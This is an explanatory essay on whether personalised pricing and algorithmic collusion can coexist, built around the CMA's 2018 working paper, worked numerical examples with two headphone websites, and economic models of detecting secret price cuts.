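# Personalised pricing and algorithmic collusion: why the two may not work together, and what that means for enforcement

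## What personalised pricing and collusion each require

Pricing software sets or recommends prices using data on costs, stock, rivals' prices or the customer. Airlines, hotels and retailers have used it for decades, and many sellers on Amazon now depend on it. It has raised two separate worries. One is personalised pricing, where a firm charges each customer what data suggest that customer will pay. The other is algorithmic collusion, where software helps rival firms hold prices above the competitive level, possibly without any agreement between them. *Pricing algorithms* (2018), by economists at the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main competition and consumer protection body, argued that the two are unlikely to occur in the same market. Whether that is right depends on what each practice needs in order to work.

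Suppose two websites, A and B, sell the same headphones, which they buy from a supplier for £40 a pair. A hundred people a day want a pair. Fifty would pay up to £100 and the other fifty up to £60, and all of them buy from whichever site is cheaper. If the sites compete on price, each undercuts the other until the price is close to £40 and almost all the profit is gone. If they could act as a single firm with a single price, they would charge £100, sell fifty pairs and make a profit of £3,000 a day. A price of £60 would attract all hundred buyers but earn only £2,000. If the single firm could also tell the two groups apart, it would charge the first £100 and the second £60, and make £4,000. Collusion would therefore be profitable, and collusion with personalised prices more so, if the sites could manage both at once.

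### Who sees which price

Under uniform pricing, everyone sees the same price at any given moment. Dynamic pricing changes that price over time in response to demand, supply or rivals' prices, but the price is still the same for everyone at any one moment. Under personalised pricing, two people can see different prices at the same moment because the seller has different data about them. The CMA defines personalised pricing as using information about people's conduct or characteristics to set them different prices, individually or by group, "based on what the business thinks they are willing to pay". US officials often call it surveillance pricing.

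Some familiar cases don't fit neatly into one of these categories. An air fare that rises as departure approaches is dynamic. According to the CMA's *dynamic pricing* (2025), such prices generally reflect bookings so far, remaining capacity and the time left, and in air travel they can also reflect competitors' prices. People who book late often have to travel, so the rising fare does roughly sort customers by what they will pay, but it uses no data about the individual. EU consumer law makes the same distinction. *Pricing algorithms*, by Hoyng, Vandenborre and Janssens, quotes the relevant directive, which requires traders to tell consumers when automated decision-making has personalised a price and exempts "dynamic" or "real-time" pricing that involves no such personalisation. The CMA defines dynamic pricing more narrowly than everyday usage does, as only rapid and frequent changes in response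 to demand. This excludes the sale of Oasis concert tickets, in which Ticketmaster released some standing tickets at one price and, once those had sold, the rest at a much higher one.

A student discount falls inside the CMA's definition of personalised pricing, because the definition covers groups. Economists call this third-degree price discrimination, which means charging different prices to groups that the seller can tell apart by a visible trait. (Second-degree discrimination offers everyone the same menu, such as a quantity discount, and lets them choose. First-degree, or perfect, discrimination charges each customer the most they would pay.) For collusion, though, a student discount is much like an ordinary price, because the seller advertises it and a rival can read the terms and match them.

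Personalised pricing is least visible to rivals when a seller emails vouchers to selected customers. Suppose site A lists the headphones at £100 and emails a £40 voucher only to visitors whom its software has marked as reluctant. Those visitors pay £60, but site B sees only the £100 price on A's page. If A sent the voucher to everyone on its mailing list, it would be closer to a sale, and B's staff could learn of it by joining the list.

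People often confuse personalised pricing with price steering, which means ranking search results differently for different users. A site that shows expensive headphones first to visitors who seem well off changes what they notice and perhaps what they spend, but every product still has one price. The difference matters when reading the evidence. In a study for the European Commission that the CMA summarises, researchers found that 61% of 160 shopping sites personalised the ranking of offers, but prices differed in only 6% of tests, with a median gap below 1.6%. Those figures are from 2018 and may well be out of date.

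### Collusion with and without an agreement

Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion as conduct supported by a scheme of reward and punishment. For example, site A keeps its price at £100 because it expects site B to charge £100 tomorrow if A does so today, and to slash its price if A does not. Harrington points out that firms could also charge high prices without colluding, for instance by lobbying the government for a price floor.

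In explicit collusion, firms arrange to keep prices up through an agreement or some other communication. In tacit collusion, they never communicate about it, and each keeps its price up because it expects rivals to retaliate if it cuts. The CMA usually calls this tacit coordination. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, use "algorithmic collusion" only for tacit collusion that learning software produces without being programmed to. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) also counts software that carries out an ordinary cartel's agreement. The wider meaning is better for asking how any kind of software might keep prices up.

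The headphone buyer pays £100 in either case, but the law treats the two cases very differently. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2007) begins with this difference. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements to limit competition, and courts have nearly always wanted evidence that the firms communicated. Harrington attributes this to two difficulties. First, Judge Stephen Breyer thought it "close to impossible to devise a judicially enforceable remedy" for firms that simply take account of each other, since a court can hardly order a seller to ignore how its competitors will react. Second, collusion is hard to prove without evidence of communication. If B raises its price the day after A does, B may be accepting an invitation to collude, or the supplier may have raised the wholesale price to both.

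UK law is similar. The Chapter I prohibition in the Competition Act 1998 requires an agreement or a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Under CMA guidance, a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do or will probably do, but may not have contact that would influence a competitor's conduct or reveal its own plans. However, the CMA notes that it may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without showing that the firms reached any understanding.

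Lawyers disagree about how far these reasons apply when software sets prices. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that the assumptions behind tolerating tacit collusion among people do not apply to algorithms, and that existing US law can reach tacit collusion by algorithms. Matthew Michaloski, an assistant attorney general in Utah, expects fully autonomous tacit collusion to be "a tricky one" under the same law, according to May (2026) in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws’ reach, Utah enforcer says*.

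### Rules and learning software

A rule-based pricing algorithm applies a rule that a person chose. Amazon offers its sellers one that matches the lowest competing price. Simple rules can produce odd results when they interact. In 2011 one bookseller's software priced a biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, at 1.27059 times a rival's price, while the rival's software set its price at 0.9983 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised the price by about 27%, and it reached $23 million before one of the sellers noticed and cut it to $106.23. The CMA puts this down to missing sanity checks, with no sign that either seller was trying to collude.

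A learning pricing algorithm finds its own policy. Harrington divides the algorithm into two parts. One part assigns a price to each situation the software can recognise, such as the pair of prices the two sites charged yesterday. The other part changes those assignments according to how much profit they bring. The software has to use prices that have worked but also try others that might work better. Q-learning, the method that researchers have studied most, keeps a running estimate of the value of every combination of situation and price. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate and occasionally tries a different one. The manager who installed it may not know why today's price is £83. Some algorithms learn only in part. A programmer chooses the factors that go into a statistical model of demand, and past sales determine how much each one counts.

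The distinction is about where a pricing policy came from, and a person or a learning algorithm can produce the same policy. Harrington gives the example of a rule that charges the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price if their prices differed. A person could write that in a line of code, or a learning algorithm could arrive at it by trial and error. In simulated markets, some learning algorithms have settled on prices above the competitive level, though many others have not. Personalised pricing doesn't need sophisticated software either. A firm could use a simple rule that takes 10% off for anyone who arrives from a discount site. Researchers whose work the CMA reviewed found prices up to 23% lower for shoppers who arrived that way.

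### The conditions for each

The CMA lists four things that firms need to collude. First, they must reach a common understanding of the terms. For the two headphone sites, that means a single price, and £100 is easy to identify. Second, they need an outcome and a division of profit that each prefers to competing. Identical sites can take half each, but differences in cost make agreement harder. If B paid its supplier only £10 a pair, B would do best with a common price of £60, while A would still want £100. Third, they must be able to detect a deviation, meaning a price cut below the collusive price, and punish it in a way that the other finds credible. Fourth, they must prevent outsiders from undermining the collusive price. A third site that could also buy at £40 would gain by selling at £90, and customers who band together to buy in bulk might refuse to pay £100.

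Personalised pricing has fewer requirements. The seller needs information about what each customer is willing to pay, and it has to prevent resale. Otherwise, if A quotes £60 to some visitors and £100 to others, the first group can buy spare pairs and sell them to the second for £80.

Perfect price discrimination requires more. The seller needs complete information on willingness to pay, a full set of pricing instruments, such as a fixed fee on top of a price per unit, and no competition, because a rival will undercut any firm that charges customers their maximum. Suppose both headphone sites could identify keen visitors perfectly. If A quotes one of these visitors £100, B quotes £95, and they keep undercutting each other towards £40. Knowing what customers would pay is worth little to a seller if they can buy the identical product elsewhere. To get close to £4,000, the sites would need something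 that limits competition between them, such as brand loyalty, shoppers who do not compare prices, or collusion.

### How much the future has to count

Suppose A and B both charge £100 and split the £3,000 daily profit, making £1,500 each. If A cuts its price by a penny, it takes all fifty keen customers and makes almost £3,000 that day. B detects the cut the next day and punishes A by dropping its own price to £40 for good, which economists call a grim-trigger strategy. A gains about £1,500 once and loses £1,500 on every later day. Whether the cut is worthwhile for A depends on how much it values profits on later days.

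Write C for a firm's profit per period when both collude, D for its profit in the period when it deviates, and N for its profit when both compete. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight the firm puts on next period's profit relative to today's, somewhere between 0 and 1. Colluding for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Deviating is worth D today and N in every period afterwards, or D + δN/(1 − δ). Collusion is the better choice when

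C/(1 − δ) ≥ D + δN/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. The numerator is what a firm gains by cheating, and the denominator is that gain plus what the firm loses in each period of punishment. A higher value means collusion is harder to sustain, because only more patient firms will stick to it. *Fighting Collusion by Permitting Price Discrimination* (Helfrich and Herweg, 2016) uses this factor to compare collusion on one price with collusion on several.

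For the headphone sites, D is £3,000, C is £1,500 and N is zero, since identical sellers who compete on price end up charging only what the product costs them. The critical discount factor is (3,000 − 1,500)/(3,000 − 0) = 0.5. Helfrich and Herweg do not cover this case, as their firms sell differentiated goods, but the result follows directly from the formula and does not depend on the size of the monopoly profit. With n identical sellers, the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n, so ten sellers would need a discount factor of at least 0.9.

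The answer also depends on how harsh the punishment is. In Harrington's two-firm example, a firm earns 4 when both price high, 6 when it alone undercuts and 2 when both price low, so the minimum discount factor under permanent punishment is again 0.5. But the rule Harrington describes punishes for only one period. A firm that undercuts therefore gains 2 today and loses 2 tomorrow. Harrington writes that the rule holds up if the software gives enough weight to future profits, but with these numbers it would have to give tomorrow's profits the same weight as today's.

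Ordinary interest over a single day leaves δ barely below 1, well above the threshold of 0.5, so by this formula almost any pair of online sellers could keep colluding once they had both started. But the formula doesn't show how they would start without talking. The same repeated game also has infinitely many other equilibria, including the one where both sites charge £40 every day.

It also assumes that each firm sees every price the other has charged by the end of the period. That is reasonable when prices are posted and firms use software to monitor them. The CMA notes that if punishment were immediate, a firm would gain nothing by cheating, so any discount factor would sustain collusion. If B took a week to notice, A would earn the doubled profit for seven days, and the daily discount factor would have to satisfy δ⁷ ≥ 0.5, or be at least about 0.91. B may never see a discount sent as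 a voucher to a customer's inbox, and if it never found out, no discount factor would be high enough to sustain collusion.

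## The CMA's 2018 argument that the two are unlikely to coexist

Most theories of algorithmic collusion in 2018 assumed that colluding firms would charge every customer the same price. The CMA, which was reviewing those theories, asked whether collusion could still work if prices differed from one customer to the next. Its answer fills only a few pages of a 63-page working paper, and it depends on whether the firms communicate. For tacit collusion, where they don't, the argument comes to this:

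1. Tacit collusion is easier in a transparent market, but transparency also lets customers compare prices, and that makes it harder to charge them personalised ones.
2. Firms that do not communicate will struggle to settle on a large number of separate prices.
3. Rivals cannot see personalised prices, so they cannot tell when a firm is secretly undercutting them and cannot punish it.
4. Tacit collusion and highly personalised pricing are therefore unlikely to occur in the same market.

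The claim about transparency is that firms would find it hard to charge personalised prices in a market that suits collusion. The claims about many prices and secret cuts are that collusion would be hard where prices are personalised. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Customers can compare prices too

Suppose site A quotes a keen visitor £100 for the headphones, and she opens site B's page in another tab. If B is competing and shows £60, A loses the sale. But if the two sites are already colluding and B also quotes her £100, B's page is no help to her. She would have to find out that her neighbour pays £60, and then either ask him to buy a pair for her or make herself look like him to the software. Some Amazon customers did something like this in 2000. The CMA recounts that they found DVDs cheaper after deleting the cookies that marked them as regular customers. (Amazon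 said it had been testing random discounts, and refunded those who had paid more.)

Once sellers collude, customers comparing sellers threaten personalised prices much less than customers telling each other what they paid. The CMA does not distinguish between these two kinds of comparison, but a site can post a list price that any rival can read while its customers do not know what other people pay.

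Openness can also help rivals more than it helps customers. Ezrachi and Stucke (2017), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, describe a study of Chile, which in 2012 made petrol stations post their prices on a government website. Stations' margins rose by 10% on average. They rose most in low-income areas, where few drivers shopped around, and rose least or even fell in high-income areas, where many did. Every driver at a given pump paid the same price, so the study cannot show what would have happened to personalised prices, but it suggests that a market can be transparent to rivals even when customers make little use of that transparency. The CMA noted in a footnote that requiring firms to be more open about how their algorithms use customers' data might benefit consumers, but might also help competitors work out each other's pricing.

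### Many prices and no communication

The CMA accepts that two firms might each have good information about what every customer will pay, and might calculate the same price for each customer. It still expects them to have trouble colluding, because setting more prices creates more chances for error.

Suppose sites A and B each charge £100 to visitors their software labels keen and £60 to those it labels reluctant. Each site's software is right 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the other's. The two sites will give a visitor the same label 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The other 18% of the time, one will quote £60 while the other quotes £100. The site that loses the sale can't tell a mistake from cheating, and if it retaliates, the collusion may break down. The CMA cites a 1996 simulation by J. H. Miller of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player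 gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The strategies that evolved there earned less when the simulation misreported 1% or 5% of moves than when it reported every move correctly.

Tacit collusion can develop slowly even when sellers have little to agree on. From 2001, petrol stations in Perth, Australia, had to submit the next day's price by 2 pm and keep to it for 24 hours, and rivals could look up the prices online. Ezrachi and Stucke cite a study by David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, who found that the six main competitors took twelve years to arrive at a stable collusive pattern. The pattern centred on Thursday price rises, which BP, the market leader, introduced at some of its stations and the others gradually copied. Sellers who charged every driver a different price would have no pattern this simple to settle on.

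Some economists doubt that three or more firms could solve this problem without communicating, even if each had only one price to set. In *Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, Ezrachi and Stucke reply that US and EU courts have long accepted that firms in concentrated markets can raise prices together without communicating. They also cite the petrol markets. This is a reasonable reply to general scepticism about tacit collusion, but petrol stations display their prices where competitors can easily see them. Ezrachi and Stucke accept in the same article that parallel pricing is harder to sustain where customers know about discounts and competitors do not.

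Firms might get round this difficulty by decoding each other's algorithms. In a 2016 model by Bruno Salcedo, which the CMA reviews, firms commit to a pricing algorithm for a while and occasionally get a chance to decode a rival's algorithm and revise their own. A firm can in effect propose a higher price by programming its algorithm to match any increase. If customers arrive often and chances to revise are rare, long-run profits come close to the monopoly level. The CMA was not persuaded that this would happen in real markets. Each firm would need to know how its rival's algorithm would react to situations that had never arisen, which is doubtful if the algorithm is a black box or if its prices are opaque and personalised. The CMA added that such decoding could be seen as a form of private communication.

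The CMA does not consider that firms might settle on a rule instead of a list of prices. The rule "charge £100, but £60 to anyone who arrives from a discount site" sets a price for every visitor, and rivals could copy it if they could work it out. The number of prices matters less than whether rivals can recognise a simple pattern behind them.

### Secret cuts

The CMA thinks software makes collusion on posted prices more stable, since it can spot a rival's price cut almost at once and respond. But software that reads a rival's website will not find the vouchers that the rival emails to selected customers. The CMA notes that markets with personalised pricing often have little public information about what customers actually paid. Firms that share no information could therefore secretly undercut the tacitly coordinated price, so the CMA expects any collusion among them to be highly unstable.

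B would still have some information, because it could notice its own sales falling. It might also pose as a customer, and the CMA lists whether cartel members could monitor one another this way as a question for further research. The CMA therefore left partly open the claim on which its conclusion most depends, that cartel members would struggle to monitor one another.

Posing as a shopper would probably be hard. Firms may base prices on combinations of traits, which a tester who changes one trait at a time would miss, and a cautious firm could recognise test profiles and show them the ordinary price. In October 2017 the CMA checked 30 products on ten websites, varying the operating system, whether the shopper had logged in and how they had reached the site. It found no personalised prices apart from advertised discounts for members. It did not test the effect of past purchases. Building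 realistic customer profiles would have cost too much, and might have meant buying goods or making bookings and then cancelling them. A rival has more money at stake than a regulator and can also use its own sales figures, so the CMA's difficulties may overstate a competitor's. Economists have since modelled what firms can infer about discounts they cannot see.

In the same paper, the CMA also describes a way personalised pricing could help collusion, by making it harder for newcomers to enter the market. Suppose a third site starts selling the headphones at £90. If A and B each charged a single price, they would have to cut it for everyone. If their software can identify the customers most likely to leave, they can offer only those customers £85 and keep charging the rest £100. The CMA calls such effects quite speculative. A would also still have to trust that B was making its private offers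 to the newcomer's customers and not to A's.

### Cartels that share their data

The CMA, however, considered personalised pricing compatible in principle with explicit collusion. Firms that have agreed not to compete can pool what they know about each customer and let software set prices as a single monopolist would. The two headphone sites would then make £4,000 a day between them instead of £3,000. Colluding firms could also use the shared data to catch members who cheat and to respond to new entrants. The CMA thought that whether firms could do this in practice depended on the quality of their data and algorithms, both of which have improved a good deal since 2018.

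It nevertheless expected few retail markets to have both. One reason it gives is that a market would have to meet all the conditions for both collusion and perfect price discrimination at once. This requirement is too strict, since a cartel can profit from fairly crude sorting. If the sites' pooled software sorted nine in ten customers of each type correctly, 45 keen buyers would pay £100, five keen buyers and 45 reluctant ones would pay £60, and five reluctant ones would see £100 and leave. The joint profit would be £3,700 a day, still well above £3,000.

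The CMA's other reason is more convincing. Members of such a cartel would have to show each other a very large number of prices while hiding the arrangement from competition authorities and from customers, who might refuse to pay if they found out. To do this, the cartel would need far more technical ability and access to information than everyone else. Trod and GB eye, which sold posters on Amazon's UK site, agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. Even though their prices were public, they had to stay in touch to check that the agreement was working and to resolve problems with the software. A cartel with personalised prices would have more to check and resolve, and would probably leave more evidence.

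A cartel might be able to share much less. *Cost Coordination* (2023) sets out a theory in which firms agree to exaggerate the costs they report to their own lower-level staff, who still tailor prices to customers. Suppose A and B both tell their pricing software that the headphones cost £60 a pair instead of £40. They need to agree on only that number, however many prices the software sets. But the two sites would still compete, and since the headphones are identical, each would undercut the other until everyone paid about £60. Personalised prices would survive only if some customers preferred one site to the other. A would also have no easy way to check what B had told its software. *Cost Coordination* acknowledges that it is unclear how profitable the resulting price discrimination would be, and that compliance happens inside each firm, where the others cannot see it.

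### A public price with private offers

The competition law professors Ezrachi and Stucke think that firms could both collude and personalise prices without any agreement. They accept that secret discounts ought to destabilise tacit collusion, and say that a competition authority might welcome them. In their model, however, only some customers get the discounts. Firms tacitly collude on a publicly posted price. Each firm then uses its data to find "high-value" customers, meaning those who will spend the most in response to the smallest inducement, and makes them private offers. Loyal customers and "low-value" ones pay the posted price. Once a high-value customer is attached to a firm, the firm raises what it charges her towards the most she will pay.

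Ezrachi and Stucke use an experiment involving about 1.5 million customers of MGM's casinos in Las Vegas to explain why a firm would not send secret discounts to everyone else as well. Some customers were loyal and would have come without a promotion. Others cost the casino money, such as skilled players who won back more than they wagered and guests who took the free perks without gambling. MGM wanted to target its promotions at people whose behaviour they would change. Choosing those people with a model built on past behaviour added between $1 million and $5 million in profit per campaign. Petrol stations might similarly post a high price for drivers who only buy fuel, and offer loyalty-card discounts to those who also buy snacks, drinks and lottery tickets.

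On this account, the posted price can hold without rivals seeing each other's private offers, because no firm finds it worthwhile to discount to ordinary customers, even in secret. Cartels that fixed list prices many customers never paid are a partial precedent. A member of a sewing thread cartel told a court that only very small clients paid the list prices. The precedent is only partial because cartel members can sort out misunderstandings by talking, unlike the firms in Ezrachi and Stucke's model.

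Ezrachi and Stucke's evidence is weaker than the model. The casino experiment measured how well one company's promotions worked. It did not test for collusion, and Ezrachi and Stucke presume that rival casinos ignored the same customers. Their other example is a2i Systems, a Danish firm whose software sets petrol prices and whose chief executive described the aim as "making margin on people who don't care". Stations using the software had margins 5% higher than those of a control group. But the software sets a price for each product at each station, so this looks more like dynamic pricing than private offers. Ezrachi and Stucke also concede that firms could compete if they disagreed about which customers were worth having: "One firm's deadbeat might be another firm's prize." However, they expect algorithms to converge on the same judgements as data accumulate.

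The CMA made two objections to the version of the model in the 2016 book *Virtual Competition*. First, firms need to monitor each other to sustain collusion, and the book doesn't explain how they could when some of them are emailing secret offers. Second, a firm that can cheat undetected will always gain by it, whatever kind of customer is involved, so secret offers should spread to loyal and low-value customers too. The CMA added that even if they did not, high-value customers might account for most of the industry's profit, and competing for them in secret would restore competition to a large part of the market.

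Whether secret offers would spread depends on what they cost to make. Suppose both sites post a price of £100, and a customer who prefers A will switch to B only to save £25. B can privately offer her a little under £75 and make nearly £35 on a pair that cost it £40. If such offers cost B nothing, A must charge £65 or less to be sure of keeping her. A could charge her £65 without any collusion, because she would pay £25 more to stay with A even if B posted a price of £40. Now suppose B has to spend £10 to identify and reach her. A can then charge up to £75 before B finds her worth poaching. Colluding on the posted price therefore lets A safely charge her £10 more, which equals the cost of the secret offer.

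The model has a different problem with low-value customers. If they bring in no profit at any price, as with MGM's skilled players, rivals have no reason to poach them, but firms also gain nothing by colluding over what they pay. If they are profitable at the collusive price, as drivers paying an inflated pump price would be, a rival gains by attracting them with a discount smaller than the margin. Ezrachi and Stucke's answer therefore works best where the profit on each customer is small compared with the cost of targeting them. Petrol may fit, although a driver who fills up every week is worth more than the margin on one tank. Headphones with a £60 margin do not, and cheaper targeting software makes the model less plausible in every market.

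The CMA allows one exception, in a footnote. A high collusive price might last for loyal and low-value customers if no more than one firm in the market had the technology to personalise prices for everyone, while the others could afford to do it only for a small high-value group. The CMA does not explain what would stop the advanced firm from poaching its rivals' ordinary customers. Possibly it would hold back because its rivals would know whom to blame. If five sites sold headphones and only A could send private offers on a large scale, the other four would suspect A as soon as their sales fell, and could threaten to cut their posted prices. If all five could send such offers, a site that lost sales would not know which rival to punish. The exception may cover a fair number of markets, because firms adopt new technology unevenly, but it would no longer apply once a second firm could personalise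 prices for everyone.

### How strong the claim is

The CMA states its conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. It calls tacit coordination and personalised pricing "very unlikely" to occur together in a heading, but only "unlikely" in the conclusion. In the summary, it says that extensive personalised pricing would "prima facie" make tacit coordination significantly less likely. The summary's version is the most defensible. It applies only where personalised pricing is extensive, so it has little bearing on a market where nine in ten customers pay the posted price and the tenth gets a voucher, which is roughly the market Ezrachi and Stucke had in mind.

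The CMA also does not predict which of the two practices will appear in a given market. It thought personalised pricing needed more information and computing power than tacit coordination, and that firms would also weigh the chance of being caught. It did not suggest personalised pricing as a cure for collusion, and firms that do not collude can still treat some customers badly. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, nevertheless headlined its report "CMA: collusion could be addressed with personalised pricing".

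The paper covers only the economics, not whether tacit coordination by algorithms could break competition law. Its argument rests on the general theory of collusion, with no data from a market where both practices might have occurred together. The CMA had found little personalised pricing to study. Most of the simulations it reviewed gave every firm the same algorithm and did not test whether a firm would gain by switching to another. According to the CMA's *Algorithms* (2021), notable papers showing that pricing algorithms can learn to collude appeared only after the 2018 paper.

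Of the three claims behind the conclusion, the one about secret cuts most needs testing, because even a perfect understanding about prices would be hard to enforce if rivals could not see or infer each other's personalised prices. If they could, the number of prices would be mainly a computing problem, which software handles well. Testing the claim about many prices means finding out whether software can settle on a common pattern without anyone communicating. The claim about transparency needs evidence on what customers learn about the prices others pay. The CMA also assumed that undetected cheating is profitable, without asking whether targeting makes cheating more tempting than it is under a single price, a question later models address directly.

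The argument also leaves out firms that share information through a common supplier without agreeing to share it with each other. The CMA considered a common supplier of pricing software the most immediate collusion risk, but did not examine how one would affect its argument that personalised pricing and collusion are unlikely to coexist. A company that set prices for both headphone sites could see every voucher that either of them sent.

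## Can rivals detect a secret personalised discount?

Firms made secret price cuts long before they had software to target them, and economists have studied how rivals detect such cuts. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treated policing a collusive price as a problem of information. He expected cartels to aim for a "price structure of some complexity" rather than a single price, because buyers differ in how much they order and how urgently they need it, and a cartel that ignores these differences gives up profit. Whatever the prices, members still had to detect when one of them was secretly charging less.

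### Leaks and lost customers

A rival may simply hear about a discount. If each customer who receives one has a probability p of revealing it to a rival, the chance that at least one of n customers does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Stigler calculated that if p is 1%, a hundred discounts give a 63% chance of discovery, and a thousand make it almost certain. He remarked that nobody had yet invented a way to tell many customers about a price cut without any rival hearing of it. Emailed vouchers come close, but the risk still rises with the number sent. If only one recipient in 10,000 would reveal site A's discount, 5,000 vouchers would carry a 39% risk of discovery. The formula assumes that leaks are independent. If A's software could recognise everyone who works for site B and leave them off the list, sending more vouchers might add little risk.

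A leak is also less useful to B when the collusive prices are personalised. If everyone is supposed to pay £100 for the headphones, one receipt for £60 shows that A has cheated. But if the sites are tacitly charging keen customers £100 and reluctant ones £60, B also has to work out whether A classed this customer as keen or reluctant.

Stigler thought the basic evidence of cheating was lost business, since a secret discount that attracts nobody is not worth offering. But firms lose business for innocent reasons too. *Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) illustrates this with six sellers who all charge the same price and 60 buyers a week who choose among them at random. Each seller can expect ten sales a week, but a given seller will make six or fewer about one week in nine, even though nobody is cheating.

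Persistent cheating is easier to spot. Suppose fifty keen buyers a day choose at random between the two headphone sites, so that B sells 25 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If A secretly takes a fifth of B's customers, B will sell about 20 a day. One day that low could easily be chance. After a week, B will be about 35 sales short, against a standard deviation of about nine, and a shortfall that large has roughly a one in 10,000 probability of happening by chance.

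Secret discounts are also easier to detect when there are many customers. Stigler calculated how many extra sales a firm could take from a rival before the rival grew suspicious. With two sellers and customers who return 95% of the time, the limit was 6.9% of average sales in a market with 20 regular buyers, but only 1.5% with 400. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of buyers, so his formula gives about 0.15% for 40,000 buyers. On these figures, a large online shop should be good at noticing secret discounts.

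However, these calculations assume that each customer's choice is independent of the others'. B can lose many sales at once after a bad review or a change in a search engine's rankings, and having more customers does not average that out. If total demand varies, B also needs to know how much the whole market sold that week. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that in the setting Stigler described, firms could see each other's sales but not prices. Online retailers rarely publish weekly sales figures for individual products.

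Stigler expected collusion to hold up well against small buyers, because a firm would have to offer secret cuts to so many of them that word would get out. Software that targets discounts weakens that argument by making such cuts cheaper to offer and easier to hide. He also expected collusion to be hard to police where the buyers keep changing, as in construction, because a firm cannot tell that it has lost a customer it never had. This problem applies much more to headphones, which people buy every few years, than to groceries or broadband.

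### How likely detection has to be

Firms do not need to be sure of catching a cheat. A simple calculation, worked out for this report, gives a rough idea of how small a chance of detection may be enough. Suppose A and B each earn £1,500 a period from collusion. A secretly wins a share s of B's customers every period, at close to the full price, so it earns 1 + s times as much. Each period B catches A with probability q, and from then on neither site makes any profit.

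Let W be the value of cheating, measured in units of one period's collusive profit. A earns 1 + s now, and with probability 1 − q it is in the same position next period, so

W = 1 + s + δ(1 − q)W, which gives W = (1 + s)/(1 − δ(1 − q)).

Colluding honestly is worth 1/(1 − δ). That is at least as much as W when

q ≥ s(1 − δ)/δ.

If A can take a fifth of B's customers and the discount factor is 0.9, B needs only about a 2% chance (q) of catching A each period to make secret discounting no more profitable than colluding. A would go undetected for 45 periods on average, but a site that colludes for ever has £15,000 to lose. With a discount factor of 0.5, q has to be 20%. The CMA's premise is strictly true only when q is zero.

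The fraction (1 − δ)/δ is the interest rate per period, so q must be at least s times the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5% a year, B would need only a 1% chance of catching A in a year. That is hard to believe because the punishment requires firms to give up all their profits for ever, and few would do that over one rival's vouchers. If the sites would still earn 80% of their collusive profits by competing, the required probability is five times higher, or about 11% with a discount factor of 0.9.

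The calculation also assumes that A takes five customers a day from B, though A could choose to take fewer. If it took one a day, B would be only seven sales short after a week, well within ordinary variation. But the calculation overstates the profit from cheating, because it ignores what the discounts cost A.

### False alarms and price wars

The most serious omission is that B might punish A when A has done nothing wrong. Say this happens with probability f each period, and let q now be the probability of punishment when A does cheat. The condition becomes

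q ≥ s(1 − δ)/δ + (1 + s)f.

Under the rule that Stigler used for his table, a firm would suspect an innocent rival in about one round in ten. This makes f 10%, and with s and δ still at 0.2 and 0.9, q has to be at least 14%. The value of collusion to each site also falls, from £15,000 to about £7,900, because a false suspicion will eventually end it. B could easily catch A often enough by being suspicious of everything, but it would be much harder for B to react to cheating without also reacting to bad luck.

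Temporary punishments reduce the cost of these mistakes. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that choose how much to produce. They can't see each other's output, only the market price, which falls if a firm overproduces or demand is weak. As long as the price stays above an agreed trigger, each firm produces its share of the monopoly output. When the price drops below the trigger, they all switch to the larger output they would choose if they were competing. After a fixed number of periods, they go back to colluding.

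No firm cheats in this equilibrium, so weak demand sets off every price war, and all the firms know it. They still fight each war because cheating would become profitable if they left low prices unpunished. An authority that sees occasional price collapses should not assume that attempts at collusion are failing, since the collapses may sustain the collusion.

Headphone sellers would find this scheme harder to run. In the model, everyone sees the same market price and so knows when a price war has begun and when it will end. With headphones, only B knows that its sales are poor, so if it responds to a bad week by cutting its price, A may mistake the cut for cheating. Green and Porter also thought it natural to assume that firms had set up such a complicated scheme by explicit agreement. Their model shows that collusion can survive when firms cannot see each other's actions, but it does not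 show that firms would start colluding without talking.

### What better forecasts do

Forecasting software should reduce false suspicions of cheating, because a site that has predicted a slow week will not blame its rival for it. But a site that wants to cheat can also use the forecasts to choose when undercutting will be most profitable. Martin and Rasch studied both effects in one model in *Collusion by Algorithm* (2022), and published a later version as *Demand forecasting, signal precision, and collusion with hidden actions* (2024).

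In the 2022 version, demand in each period is equally likely to be strong or zero, and two firms receive the same forecast of it. Some customers are loyal to one firm, and the others buy from the cheapest firm they know of. To win customers who aren't loyal, a firm has to pay to promote a lower price. Neither firm can see the other's prices or promotions. If the forecast was for strong demand but a firm sells nothing, a temporary price war follows.

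Collusive profits first fall and then rise as forecasts improve. When forecasts are only just good enough to make promotion worthwhile, poaching customers brings in very little. Better forecasts make a firm more confident that a promotion will pay for itself, so poaching becomes more tempting and price wars have to cost the firms more to deter it. Once forecasts are nearly perfect, the firms hardly ever mistake a lack of demand for cheating, so price wars become rare and profits recover. If the firms could see each other's prices, forecast quality would not affect collusive profits in this model.

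The dip in profits is small in the numerical example. Profits are lowest when forecasts are right about 89% of the time, where the formula puts them only 0.6% below their level at either end. Forecast accuracy matters more for whether the firms can collude at all. They need a discount factor of at least 0.67 when prices are visible, but when prices are hidden and the discount factor is 0.7, they can collude only if forecasts are right at least 93% of the time. At that accuracy, profits jump to about 6% above the competitive level.

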